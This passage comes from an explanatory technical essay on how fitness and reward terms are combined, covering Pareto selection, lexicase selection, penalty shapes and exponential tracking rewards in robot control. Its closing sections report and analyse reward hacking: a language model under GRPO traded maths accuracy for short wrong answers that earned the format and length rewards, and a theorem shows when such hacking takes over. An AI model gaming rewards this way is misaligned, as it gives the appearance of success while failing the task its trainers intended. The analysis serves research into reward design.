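Another option is not to combine the terms at all during the search. The algorithm looks for as much of the Pareto front as it can and the designer chooses from it afterwards. The best-known evolutionary version is NSGA-II, short for Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II. It works roughly as follows:

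1. Score every controller on each term separately.
2. Find the controllers that no other dominates, and give them rank one.
3. Set them aside, find the controllers that are now undominated, and give them rank two. Continue until every controller has a rank.
4. Choose parents by rank. Between two of equal rank, prefer the one with fewer close neighbours on the front, which keeps the population spread out.

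A, B and C would all have rank one. A controller that scored (3, 3) would have rank two, because B dominates it.

Barlow (2004), in *Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used a very similar algorithm to evolve programs that steer a simulated drone to a radar and circle it. He would have preferred a weighted sum if he had known the relative importance of his terms in advance, but he didn't. He kept four measures separate:

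- Distance to the radar over the flight, relative to the starting distance
- Distance to the radar while circling
- Time spent flying with level wings before arrival
- Sharp changes in roll angle

Each run evolved 500 programs for 600 generations and tested every program on 30 simulated four-hour flights. Barlow also tried leaving out some of the four measures. With only the first, the drones flew almost straight to the radar by constantly swerving left and right, which could make a real aircraft unstable. Adding level time produced steadier flight but poor circling. He got the behaviour he wanted only when he used all four measures.

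A front has no single winner, so Barlow needed another way to judge each run. He set a minimum standard for each of the four measures, largely from watching early results. For example, the drone had to circle at an average distance of less than 2 nautical miles and fly level for at least 1,000 seconds. A run succeeded if it produced at least one program that met all four standards:

| Radar | Successful runs out of 50 | Acceptable programs per run, out of 500 |
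|---|---|---|
| Stationary, always on | 45 | 63 |
| Stationary, on and off at regular intervals | 25 | 38 |
| Stationary, on and off at irregular intervals | 29 | 47 |
| Moving, on whenever it is in position | 36 | 45 |

The method reliably found good controllers for the easiest radar. But even there, about seven out of eight programs in the average final population failed at least one of the standards. Barlow acknowledges that the cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that this matters less than arbitrary weights would, because he applied the cutoffs only after evolution had finished.

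Barlow compared different sets of measures, and compared evolution from scratch with evolution in stages, so these numbers don't show that Pareto selection beats a weighted sum. A weighted sum with well-chosen weights might have found acceptable controllers just as often, but Barlow would have had to choose those weights.

### Filtering by one criterion at a time

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, also avoids adding up the terms. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2022) sets out the procedure. To choose one parent, the algorithm:

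1. puts the criteria in random order;
2. keeps only the candidates that are exactly the best on the first criterion;
3. filters the survivors by the next criterion, and so on, until one is left; and
4. chooses at random if several remain after the last criterion.

It shuffles the criteria again for the next parent, so each one sometimes comes first.

Strict lexicase selection never chooses B from the three driving behaviours. If speed comes first, only A survives, and if care comes first, only C does. Lexicase selection has no weights, but with a few continuous terms it still favours extremes. If the filter kept every candidate with at least 40% of the best remaining score, B would survive the first round along with one of the extremes and win the second. That tolerance is much looser than those researchers normally use.

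Lexicase selection suits tasks with many criteria and frequent ties, such as a long list of tests that a controller either passes or fails. A controller that passes most of the tests will often survive several rounds. *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones* (2018) notes that plain lexicase works well for discrete scores, and uses epsilon-lexicase, which adds a tolerance, for continuous ones. In its simulated walking task, the best variant kept candidates that scored within 0.05 of the highest score among the remaining candidates.

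Moore and Stanton (2017), in *Lexicase Selection Outperforms Previous Strategies for Incremental Evolution of Virtual Creature Controllers*, tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall and reach a target. Each of the 100 possible wall heights was a separate criterion. Simulating every height in every generation would have been slow, so they drew a few at random each time. They counted controllers as tied if their results were within a small percentage of the best.

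Their first setting used 5 heights per generation and a tolerance of 5%. On average, the best controller from each run crossed 70 of the 100 walls. This was significantly better than training on the highest wall alone or on one random height per generation, but not significantly better than three strategies designed for this task, which raised and lowered the wall in cycles and used the same number of simulations.

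A later setting, with 10 heights per generation, a tolerance of 10% and five times as many generations, crossed 85 walls and did significantly better than the specialised strategies, though no controller crossed every wall. It also used 2.5 million simulations, compared with 250,000 for the specialised strategies, so the claim in the title rests partly on extra computing. When Moore and Stanton held the number of simulations constant, using more than two heights per generation generally made the results worse, probably because it left fewer generations.

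They also mention an earlier study of walking robots with three objectives, in which NSGA-II did slightly better than lexicase selection, which did better than a traditional genetic algorithm. They suggest that three objectives may be too few for lexicase to perform at its best.

*The Limits of Lexicase Selection in an Evolutionary Robotics Task*, a follow-up by Moore and Stanton, tested less varied wall heights. They drew all 10 heights from part of the range and kept that part fixed for up to 5,000 generations, the entire run. Using three quarters of the range did no significant harm. Using a tenth or a quarter did, and long periods without a change made it worse, because the robots became specialists. Even under the worst settings, robots crossed about 60 walls on average. Walls above the halfway height remained difficult under most settings.

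These experiments provide little evidence about conflicting terms such as speed and care. A robot that can climb a high wall can often climb a low one too, so one controller can do well on most of the criteria. In the driving example, however, any gain in speed beyond B reduces care.

### Unwanted behaviours on the front

A behaviour can be on the Pareto front and still be unacceptable to the designer. In the driving example, A and C are both on the front. The front excludes only dominated behaviours, and a behaviour that scores extremely well on one minor term is hard to dominate, even if it does the task badly.

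For example, in Barlow's drone experiments, a drone that flies straight and level for four hours in any direction gets perfect scores for level time and for avoiding sharp turns. A drone that turns towards the radar spends slightly less of its approach level, so it can't dominate the one that ignores the radar. Barlow warned that a controller could score very well on these two measures and still be "completely inept". He therefore used only the distance measure for the first 200 generations, so that most of the population could find the radar before the other measures counted. This helped the search but didn't remove the aimless drone from the Pareto front, which a hard constraint on the distance to the radar would do.

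Adding terms makes the problem worse. Apart from exact ties, a new term never removes a behaviour from the front, and it often adds others. B dominates a driver that scores (3, 3), but if the designer adds a term for quietness and that driver is quieter than B, the driver joins the front. A weighted sum lets the designer give quietness a very small weight, whereas Pareto sorting treats it as equal to speed and care.

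None of these methods protects against false measurements either. If Feldt's faulty brake simulator gave a controller zero penalties on all four criteria, no controller that worked as intended could dominate it. Worst-term scoring would give it a perfect score, and lexicase selection would keep it whatever the order of the criteria.

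## What squaring, absolute values and caps do to the ranking

Pareto sorting, worst-term scoring and lexicase selection all replace the weighted sum. A designer can instead keep the sum and its weights and change only the function applied to each error, and this is often enough to change the top-ranked controller.

### One large error or three moderate ones

Suppose a delivery robot makes three stops, and the designer scores it on how far from each door it leaves the parcel. One controller gets two stops exactly right and misses the third by 3 metres. Another misses all three by 1.7 metres. Each error has a weight of 1, and the lower total wins:

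| Function applied to each error | Errors of 3, 0 and 0 | Errors of 1.7, 1.7 and 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | **3** | 5.1 |
| Square | 9 | **8.67** |
| Square, capped at 4 | **4** | 8.67 |

With absolute values, each metre of error adds the same penalty. With squares, the first metre adds 1 point and the third adds 5, so the search gains most by reducing the largest error, even if several small errors grow as a result. The cap has the opposite effect because the penalty stops growing at 2 metres, so the first controller's bad miss adds no more than a 2-metre error would.

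Squaring favours spread-out errors more strongly as the number of terms grows. One error of size $E$ scores the same as $n$ equal errors of $E/n$ under absolute values and of $E/\sqrt{n}$ under squares. Over 100 stops, a squared score ranks a robot that misses every door by 29 centimetres above one that misses a single door by 3 metres, although the first robot's errors add up to 29 metres.

Whether the designer would object depends on the task. If customers accept a parcel within 2 metres of the door, the second controller makes all three deliveries and the first makes two. If the parcel must land on a doorstep half a metre deep, the first still makes two and the second makes none, yet the second ranks higher under the squared score.

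### Squared units

Changing a unit without adjusting the weight alters a squared term more than an absolute-value term. A factor of $k$ multiplies an absolute-value term by $k$ and a squared term by $k^2$, so switching from metres to centimetres makes an absolute error count 100 times as much and a squared error 10,000 times as much.

*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, penalises the square of the speed at which the body rocks, with a weight of −0.05. A robot that rocks at 1 radian per second loses 0.05 points. If the designers had measured the same motion in degrees per second, the robot would lose 164 points, while following the commanded velocity perfectly earns 1.5.

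Squaring shrinks errors below one and enlarges errors above one. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so a term that the designer thought of as a tenth of a point is worth a hundredth. Whether an error is above or below one depends on the unit, so half a metre shrinks to 0.25 while 50 centimetres grows to 2,500. The choice of unit therefore changes how much the squared term counts relative to the rest of the sum, although the term still ranks its own errors in the same order.

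The choice between absolute and squared errors matters most when designers scale their measurements first. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) describes a toolbox that offers both, with weights that add up to 1 so that the reward stays between −1 and 0. That range implies errors no larger than 1, so squaring shrinks nearly all of them and shrinks the smallest by the largest proportion, with an error of 10% counting as only 1%.

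One way to avoid surprises is to divide each error by a tolerance before squaring it. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for most of the terms in its cost function for a four-legged robot. It divides the error in each foot's height by 2 centimetres and the error in velocity by 0.25 metres per second. The weights, 0.25 for foot height and 0.75 for velocity, are then the penalties for an error of exactly one tolerance, whatever the units. Without the division, the same cost function would need weights of 625 and 12, which would make foot height look far more important than velocity.

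### Why a squared penalty never quite enforces a limit

Suppose a warehouse robot should drive no faster than 1 metre per second. It earns one point for each metre per second of its speed $x$, and the designer subtracts $w$ times the square of any excess over the limit. Above the limit, the score is

$$F(x) = x - w(x-1)^2$$

The slope of this function is $1 - 2w(x-1)$, which reaches zero at

$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{2w}$$

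The best-scoring robot therefore breaks the limit whatever the weight. It drives at 1.5 metres per second with a weight of 1, 1.05 with a weight of 10, and 1.005 with a weight of 100. The penalty has a slope of zero at the limit, so a tiny amount of extra speed adds almost no penalty but still earns its full reward.

If the designer penalises the plain excess instead, the score above the limit is $x - w(x-1)$, which has a slope of $1-w$. If the weight is above 1, the score falls as soon as the robot exceeds the limit, so the best speed is exactly 1. If the weight is below 1, the score keeps rising and the robot drives as fast as it can.

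Optimisation researchers call a penalty exact if some finite weight makes the best penalised solution the same as the best solution with the limit enforced. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimisation, explains that the squared penalty is generally not exact for any positive weight, while the plain penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest of the problem's Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier measures how fast the score would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly, and for the warehouse robot it is 1.

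The theorem for the plain penalty only guarantees a local optimum, a solution that beats its near neighbours. Suppose the robot earned $5x^2$ for speed instead of $x$, and lost 20 points for each metre per second over the limit. It would score 5 at the limit and less just above it, but at 5 metres per second it would earn 125, lose 80 and score 45. A search that changes the controller in small steps might stop at the limit, but a large mutation could reach the higher-scoring speeds. A squared penalty with the same weight would hold this robot to about 1.33 metres per second, because it grows faster than the reward. With a weight below 5, the squared penalty would also fail to limit the robot's speed.

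Squared penalties are also easier to use with methods that follow slopes, because they are smooth, whereas the plain penalty has a kink at the limit. But very heavy squared penalties make the score change much faster in some directions than in others, and many optimisation algorithms then perform poorly. The textbook recommends raising the weight in stages, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 or 10, and starting each search from the previous solution.

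A designer can also start the penalty below the limit. With a weight of 10, a squared penalty on any speed above 0.95 gives the original robot a best speed of exactly 1. That result depends on the reward for speed, so if the designer later doubles that reward, the robot drives at 1.05, above the limit. A sudden jump in the penalty at the limit, like the one Feldt used for his brake, also removes the incentive for small violations.

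### The arm that stopped short

A squared error also has almost no slope near its target, so a controller gains little from the last bit of accuracy. Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, measured the effect on a robot arm with one joint. The arm starts hanging straight down, and its motor has to lift it by 90 degrees and hold it there. At each step, the controller loses 5 times the squared angle error plus 0.1 times the squared angular velocity. They left out any penalty on motor voltage, which would have given the controller a reason to let the arm sag, since holding it up takes voltage.

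The controller learned to move the arm quickly but left it well short of the target. Engel and Babuška then tried absolute values and square roots with the same two weights. For each function they ran 50 experiments of 200 trials, and each trial lasted 2 seconds, or 100 steps. They averaged the error over the last 25 samples of each experiment:

| Function | Mean lasting error | In degrees | Share of the total penalty from the first 10 steps |
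|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1416 | 8.1 | over 90% |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | 2.6 | about 60% |
| Square root | 0.2492 | 14.3 | about 40% |

The conversion to degrees assumes that the errors are in radians, like the other angles in the paper. The last column gives each function's result for the same recorded movement.

Engel and Babuška blame squaring because it magnifies large errors and speeds, and arithmetic with their weights supports this. With squares, a lasting error of 0.1416 radians adds a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Each step at 10 radians per second adds 10 points, as much as holding that error for an entire trial. With absolute values, the penalties per step are 0.71 points for the error and 1 point for the movement, so one fast step adds less than two steps of error.

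Discounting makes the problem worse because the fast movement comes first and the lasting error later. Engel and Babuška compare a controller that reaches the target with a slower one that stops short. The slower one has the better total for nearly the whole trial. A longer trial would eventually reverse this order without discounting, but with discounting the order never reverses.

This comparison explains why stopping short can beat a fast, accurate movement, but it doesn't show that stopping short is the best behaviour under the squared score. The arm could move at the slower controller's pace and then creep the rest of the way. Covering the last 0.1416 radians in one second loses only about 0.1 points for velocity in total, the same as the lasting error loses in a single step. Creeping should therefore score higher, but the squared score rewards it so little that it is hard to find, and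 the search probably missed it.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of squaring. The weights stayed at 5 for angle and 0.1 for velocity, so replacing squares with absolute values changed how much velocity counted relative to angle. At the start of the lift, with an error of 90 degrees and a speed of 10 radians per second, the squared penalties are 12.3 for the error and 10 for the speed. The absolute-value penalties are 7.9 and 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the lighter velocity penalty. Engel and Babuška argue against lowering the velocity weight instead, because nobody can know the right value in advance and a very low one slows learning. They don't report results for other weights.

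More emphasis on small errors doesn't always help. The square root emphasises them most and did worst on average. Some of its experiments ended with almost no error and others with large errors or oscillations, and Engel and Babuška don't know why. Squares emphasise small errors less than absolute values do, but produced faster early learning.

### A car that follows at the wrong distance

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, found the same pattern in a simulated car that has to keep a safe distance behind another. The learned controller's lasting error was 0.27 metres when the reward used the squared error and 0.0029 metres when it used the absolute error.

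A numerical optimiser also computed the best possible behaviour. Under the squared score, that behaviour had a lasting error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The squared score therefore ranked an accurate controller highest, but the learning algorithm stopped before reaching it.

Squaring may explain why the learned controller left a distance error of 0.27 metres. Wang and colleagues divided the distance error by 15 metres, squared it and gave it a weight of one third, so an error of 0.27 metres adds about 0.0001 points to the penalty per step, or 0.06 over 600 steps. The learned controller's total penalty was 9.24, so removing the error completely would have improved the score by less than 1%. With absolute values, the same error would add 3.6 points over 600 steps, compared with a total of 20.3.

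Absolute values made the car's acceleration change abruptly, which passengers find uncomfortable. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the squares and added a penalty on accumulated error. The first version starts accumulating errors only at step 125, when the car should have settled. The second gives errors more weight as time passes. The lasting error fell to 0.0073 metres with the first version and 0.0092 metres with the second, without large spikes in the rate at which acceleration changed.

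Other designs reduce the small remaining error in different ways. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) changes the reward and also gives the controller an integrator, which sums a signal over time so that the correction can keep growing while an error persists. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) clips its error penalties and adds a bonus for any error below 0.05. The bonus rises from 1 point to 2 as the error approaches zero, which creates a steep slope where a squared penalty is flat.

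### Bell-shaped tracking rewards

A cap stops one huge error from outweighing the other terms. But while an error is above its cap, reducing it slightly doesn't change the score, so the search proceeds as if the term were missing from the sum.

A smoother kind of cap is the reward that legged robots often earn for following a command, as in *CARO*:

$$r = \exp(-e^2/\sigma)$$

Here $e$ is the error and $\sigma$ sets the width of the bell. In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) prefer an exponential reward to a plain negative error because the exponential is bounded, which stabilises training and makes the weights easier to choose.

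The bell is flat in two places. Near the target it behaves like a squared penalty, so small errors cost almost nothing. Far from the target, large improvements earn almost nothing. How far apart the two flat regions lie depends on the width, and recent designs differ a great deal. *Bridging the Gap* uses the equivalent of $\sigma = 0.25$ for velocity, while *Around the World* (2026), on a robot that weighs 270 grams, uses 0.005. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) prints its formula without the square, which gives a sharp peak at the target instead of a rounded top. The table shows the reward for a given speed error, before weighting:

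| Speed error (m/s) | Bell, σ = 0.25 | Bell, σ = 0.005 | Sharp peak, width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With the wide bell, halving an error of 0.1 metres per second adds only 0.03 points. If the finer control loses more than that on the motor effort or smoothness terms, the robot scores higher by leaving the error alone. The narrow bell adds 0.47 points for the same improvement, but it gives no useful signal to a robot that is off by half a metre per second. That may not matter for such a small robot, which presumably receives slower commands.

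Suppose a robot should walk at 1.5 metres per second and the wide bell scores its speed. Standing still earns 0.0001 points per time step, and walking at 0.5 metres per second earns 0.02. If the first clumsy steps also bring a small risk of falling, standing still scores higher overall.

The humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that halted in front of obstacles had a bell-shaped tracking reward, and with that reward alone it never crossed the hardest ones. The robot has no odometry (a running estimate of its own position), so the designers couldn't reward it for getting closer to a goal. Instead, they added a bonus of 1.5 points for any speed between 30% and 150% of the commanded speed. If the command is 1 metre per second and $\sigma$ is 0.25, the tracking term, which has a weight of 2, gives 0.04 points for standing still and 0.28 for walking at 0.3 metres per second. The bonus raises the latter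 to 1.78. The bonus is flat too, but it covers speeds at which the tracking term gives little reward.

Bells also affect whether a controller spreads out its errors or concentrates them. If each of the delivery robot's three stops had its own bell with a width of 0.25, the controller with one bad miss would score 2 and the one with three moderate misses would score 0.00003. If the designer instead applied a single bell to the sum of the squared errors, the controller with three moderate misses would win at any width, because its sum is 8.67 and the other controller's is 9.

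In *Bridging the Gap*, errors in forward and sideways velocity share one bell-shaped reward term, and the error in turning speed has another with half the weight. A robot that has trouble doing everything at once would therefore gain little by sacrificing sideways accuracy completely for forward accuracy, but it could score best by walking well and ignoring commands to turn.

### Choosing the width of the bell

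No single width $\sigma$ suits every term, because the terms measure different quantities. *APEX* (2025) uses values from 0.01 for joint positions to 0.3 for linear velocity.

Xie and colleagues looked for a principle. They train a humanoid to imitate human movements such as kicks and punches, with rewards of the form $\exp(-x/\sigma)$, where $x$ is usually a mean squared error. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the best $\sigma$ equals the average $x$ of the fully trained controller. The slope of the reward points to the same answer. Its size is

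$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{-x/\sigma}$$

which, for a given error, is greatest when $\sigma = x$. By this rule, a width of 0.25 suits a robot whose speed is typically off by 0.5 metres per second, and 0.005 suits one that is off by 0.07.

The rule is circular, because the designer doesn't know how accurate the controller will become until training is over. Xie and colleagues therefore start with a wide bell and keep a running average of the error. Whenever the average falls below the current width, they narrow the bell to match, and never widen it. In one punching movement, the width for the head and hands shrank by about two thirds between 5,000 and 150,000 training steps.

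They compared this method with four fixed sets of widths, training each policy from three random seeds and testing it on 1,000 episodes. The better fixed sets each did well on some movements and worse on others, while the adaptive widths came close to the best result on every movement. One drawback of adaptive widths is that the reward no longer measures progress. A controller whose error always equals the current width gets 0.37 points per step at both the start and end of training, however much it has improved.

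Raising the weight on a tracking term also makes its slope steeper relative to the other terms, but the evidence that this improves tracking is weak. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned the training of a four-legged robot. A run with tracking weights of 5.0 and 2.5 ended with a velocity error of 0.29. A run with weights of 7.0 and 3.5 ended with an error of 0.27, but it also trained for about twice as long. After a later increase in the tracking weights, the total reward rose from 153.0 to 174.1, but the error also rose, from 0.266 to 0.282. Differences in error this small between individual runs could be due to chance. The higher reward is not evidence of better tracking, since a heavier weight gives more reward for the same behaviour.

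### When squaring rescues the balanced behaviour

Squaring can make a balanced behaviour win when no weights on the plain terms would. The three driving behaviours from the previous section scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and care. Measured as shortfalls from an ideal of 10 on each term, they compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Shortfalls | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: races around | 0 and 10 | **10** | 100 |
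| B: drives moderately | 6 and 6 | 12 | **72** |
| C: stands still | 10 and 0 | **10** | 100 |

With squares, B wins at any speed weight between 0.36 and 0.64, a slightly wider range than with the worst-term rule.

Squaring the shortfalls still leaves some balanced behaviours ranked below the extremes. At equal weights, a driver that scores the same on both terms needs more than 2.9 points on each to beat the extremes, compared with 5 in a plain sum. Higher powers reduce this threshold further, to 1.6 with fourth powers. As the power grows, the ranking approaches that of worst-term scoring, under which any score above zero is enough.

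B wins because an extra point of speed or care counts for more when a behaviour has little of it. Other functions with diminishing returns also favour balance. If the designer caps each term's score at 6 points, A and C score 6 and B scores 8. Capping each shortfall at 6 points favours the extremes, because A and C then lose 6 each and B loses 12. Squaring the scores instead of the shortfalls also favours the extremes, by 100 to 32.

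The result depends on the ideal the designer chooses. If the designer sets it at 20 instead of 10, perhaps to encourage the robot to keep improving, the squared shortfalls add up to 500 for A and C and 512 for B. At equal weights, B wins only if the ideal is below 17. Above that, the shortfalls are all so large that squaring them does little to distinguish a bad one from a worse one, and the robot goes back to racing into the furniture or standing still.

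## Terms that pay out separately

Some researchers argue that adding the terms together is itself the problem. Changing a weight, a unit or the function applied to an error doesn't remove the addition. In a sum, the system gets credit for each term even when it fails at its task, and auxiliary terms are usually easier to satisfy than the primary one. A search that follows the score can therefore drift towards behaviour that satisfies only the auxiliary terms.

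Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are controllers too, since they map the text so far to the next piece of text. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0.2 points for a short answer, and that no answer to this problem can be both. Working through the problem at length succeeds with probability $\rho$, so it earns $\rho$ points on average. A short wrong answer always earns 0.2. With weights $w_P$ on the primary term and $w_A$ on the auxiliary one, the short wrong answer has the better average score when

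$$w_A > \rho\,w_P$$

If a correct solution earns 1, a weight of 0.2 on a separate term is safe when the model solves the problem 60% of the time, because trying to solve it earns 0.6 on average. The same weight is unsafe at a 10% success rate, where the average is only 0.1. A training set usually includes both kinds of problem, so a weight that suits one problem can be wrong for the next.

The success rate also changes during training. A model that could learn to solve 60% of the problems may solve only 10% at the start and converge on short wrong answers, much as the simulated humanoid that kept falling converged on standing still.

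### Multiplying the terms

The obstacle-avoidance score quoted earlier as an example of a product comes from Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, who used it in 1994 to evolve neural networks for a miniature wheeled robot. They wrote it as

$$V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

Here $V$ is the average wheel speed regardless of direction, $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two signed wheel speeds, and $i$ is the strongest proximity reading, all scaled from 0 to 1. The three factors rule out standing still, spinning on the spot and pushing against a wall.

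The values below are invented, and show what would happen if the same three quantities were added:

| Behaviour | $V$ | $1-\sqrt{\Delta v}$ | $1-i$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2.0** | 0 |
| Spins at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2.0** | 0 |
| Pushes straight against a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | **2.0** | 0 |
| Drives around a cluttered room | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | **0.25** |

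Each of the three useless robots fails completely on one term and gets full marks on the other two. Whatever the weights, at least one of these robots has a higher total than the driver.

When terms are multiplied, a gain in one can still make up for a loss in another, but what matters is the proportional change in each. Doubling the speed makes up for halving the clearance from walls, unless the clearance is zero. Multiplying a factor by ten doesn't change the ranking, so weights have no effect, and a designer who wants one factor to count for more has to raise it to a power. Floreano and Mondada's square root does this for steering, so a 1% difference between the wheel speeds lowers the score by 10%.

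The score also depends on when the factors are multiplied. A robot might spend half its time pushing against a wall at full speed and the other half standing still in the open. If the designer multiplies the factors at every time step and then averages the products, the robot scores 0. If the designer averages each factor over the trial before multiplying, the robot scores 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the driver.

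### The sum that rose while accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a language model switching to auxiliary-only behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 maths problems. It could earn up to 1 point for each of three things:

- **Accuracy:** the final answer is correct.
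- **Format:** the reasoning and the answer each appear in a labelled block.
- **Length:** the response has at most 2,800 tokens (pieces of words). The reward falls to zero at 3,000, where generation stops.

The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled a group of eight answers to each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The responses also became much shorter. A short response never reaches the token limit, so it reliably earns both auxiliary rewards, although the score itself did not favour 100 tokens over 2,000.

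By the end, training had made the model worse at maths. Its accuracy averaged 37.5% over three test sets, compared with 55.9% before training.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. At each update, every term gets a priority

$$U_i = \text{softplus}\bigl(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\bigr)\left(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the term's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ measures how much the term varies, and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of "$z$ if positive, otherwise zero". The three factors favour terms that lag behind the others, vary a lot, or have stopped improving. The method then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

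With the settings used for maths ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$), if accuracy were steady at 0.09 and the other two terms at 0.94, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.9 and the others about 0.06 each. A correct answer in the wrong format would then score far higher than a wrong answer in the right format.

With adaptive weights, average accuracy reached 60.7%, but the format score fell from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3. On the average of all three measures, the model trained with equal weights still did better, by 75.4 to 66.8. Adding up the reported test scores for each set shows where the equal weights went wrong:

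| Test set | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, adaptive weights | Sum of the three scores, equal weights | Sum of the three scores, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 72.0% | 86.6% | 2.65 | **2.72** |
| AMC | 33.8% | 63.6% | **2.19** | 2.12 |
| AIME (hardest) | 6.8% | 32.0% | **1.94** | 1.16 |

On the easiest problems, the adaptively trained model scores higher even on the plain sum, so training with equal weights failed to find a behaviour that scores higher under its own objective. On the hardest problems, the short wrong answers do score higher, so a better search would not have helped.

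The results come from single training runs, and the AIME set has only 30 different problems. Other settings of the adaptive method gave average accuracies between 54.5% and 59.1%, some below the untrained model's.

The comparison with fixed weights is also weak. The only other fixed weighting they tried weighted accuracy at 1.5 and the other two terms at 0.75 each, which raised accuracy to 45.9%. Under those weights, a correct answer that earns neither auxiliary reward scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that earns both. Weights that broke this tie in favour of accuracy might have done much better.

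The adaptive method raises whichever term lags behind, whether or not it is the primary one. In this experiment, the lagging term was accuracy. If it were a worthless term that the model rarely earned, the method would push the model towards it.

Rewarding each term separately did less damage when the terms improved together. In another experiment, a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Equal weights worked well, and adaptive weights raised the overall score only from 78.9 to 79.5. Citations were harder to reward well. In one example, a model was asked to name a person, and the retrieved text contained the answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the right document but described the Department of Trade and Industry instead of naming him.

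### A theorem about symmetric scores

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version of the argument. In their model, the score has two terms, each either earned or not, and the learner chooses among three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Chance of earning the auxiliary term | Chance of earning the primary term |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the auxiliary term | 1 | $\eta$ |
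| Favours the primary term | $\eta$ | $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ |

Compatibility, $\eta$, is the probability that a response earns both terms. When a response doesn't earn both, the primary-favouring behaviour still earns the primary term with probability $\rho$.

Let $f$ be the rule that combines the two terms into a score. The theorem assumes that $f$ treats the terms alike, never gives a lower score when the learner satisfies another term, and gives a higher score for one term than for none. An equally weighted sum meets these conditions. The theorem also requires $\eta$ and $\rho$ to be below 1, and it models GRPO's average update rather than the random samples of a real run. Under these conditions, the probability of the auxiliary-favouring behaviour tends to 1, wherever the learner starts.

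The auxiliary-favouring behaviour has the better average score by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the score for the primary term alone. This gap is positive even when the task is easy. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the primary-favouring behaviour succeeds 91% of the time. Under an equal sum, it earns 1.01 points on average and the other behaviour earns 1.10. A designer who actually valued the terms at 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.83 points of value from the first and 0.19 from the second.

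The theorem describes the eventual outcome, which can come too late to matter. The takeover needed about 10,000 updates from one starting point and about a million from another. The behaviour that favours the primary term can also become more common at first, so an early check could be falsely reassuring.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that one behaviour always earns the auxiliary term, that the other does not always earn the primary term, and that both are equally likely to earn the two terms together. A language model might instead learn a fourth behaviour, such as solving most problems briefly, and adding the terms could then favour that behaviour.

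A designer whose own values are a weighted sum with $w_A > \rho\,w_P$ would even want the learner to stop optimizing the primary term.

### How normalisation can cancel a weight

Given the theorem about equal treatment, the obvious change is to give the auxiliary term a smaller weight. For a learner that follows the average score exactly, the threshold is the one derived above, $w_A/w_P = \rho$. GRPO has different thresholds because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

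In a group of eight answers where none is correct and one is short, an auxiliary weight of 0.1 on brevity gives the short answer a reward of 0.1 and the other seven zero. GRPO's normalisation turns the short answer's reward into an advantage of +2.65. A weight of 0.001 would produce the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. A lone correct answer among seven that earn no reward also gets +2.65. The weight matters only in groups that contain at least one correct answer, and these are rare on hard problems.

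Li and colleagues computed the largest safe weight for their model with groups of eight and incompatible terms ($\eta = 0$). It appears below as a fraction of the primary weight:

| Success rate $\rho$ | Following the average score | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary behaviour | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
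| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

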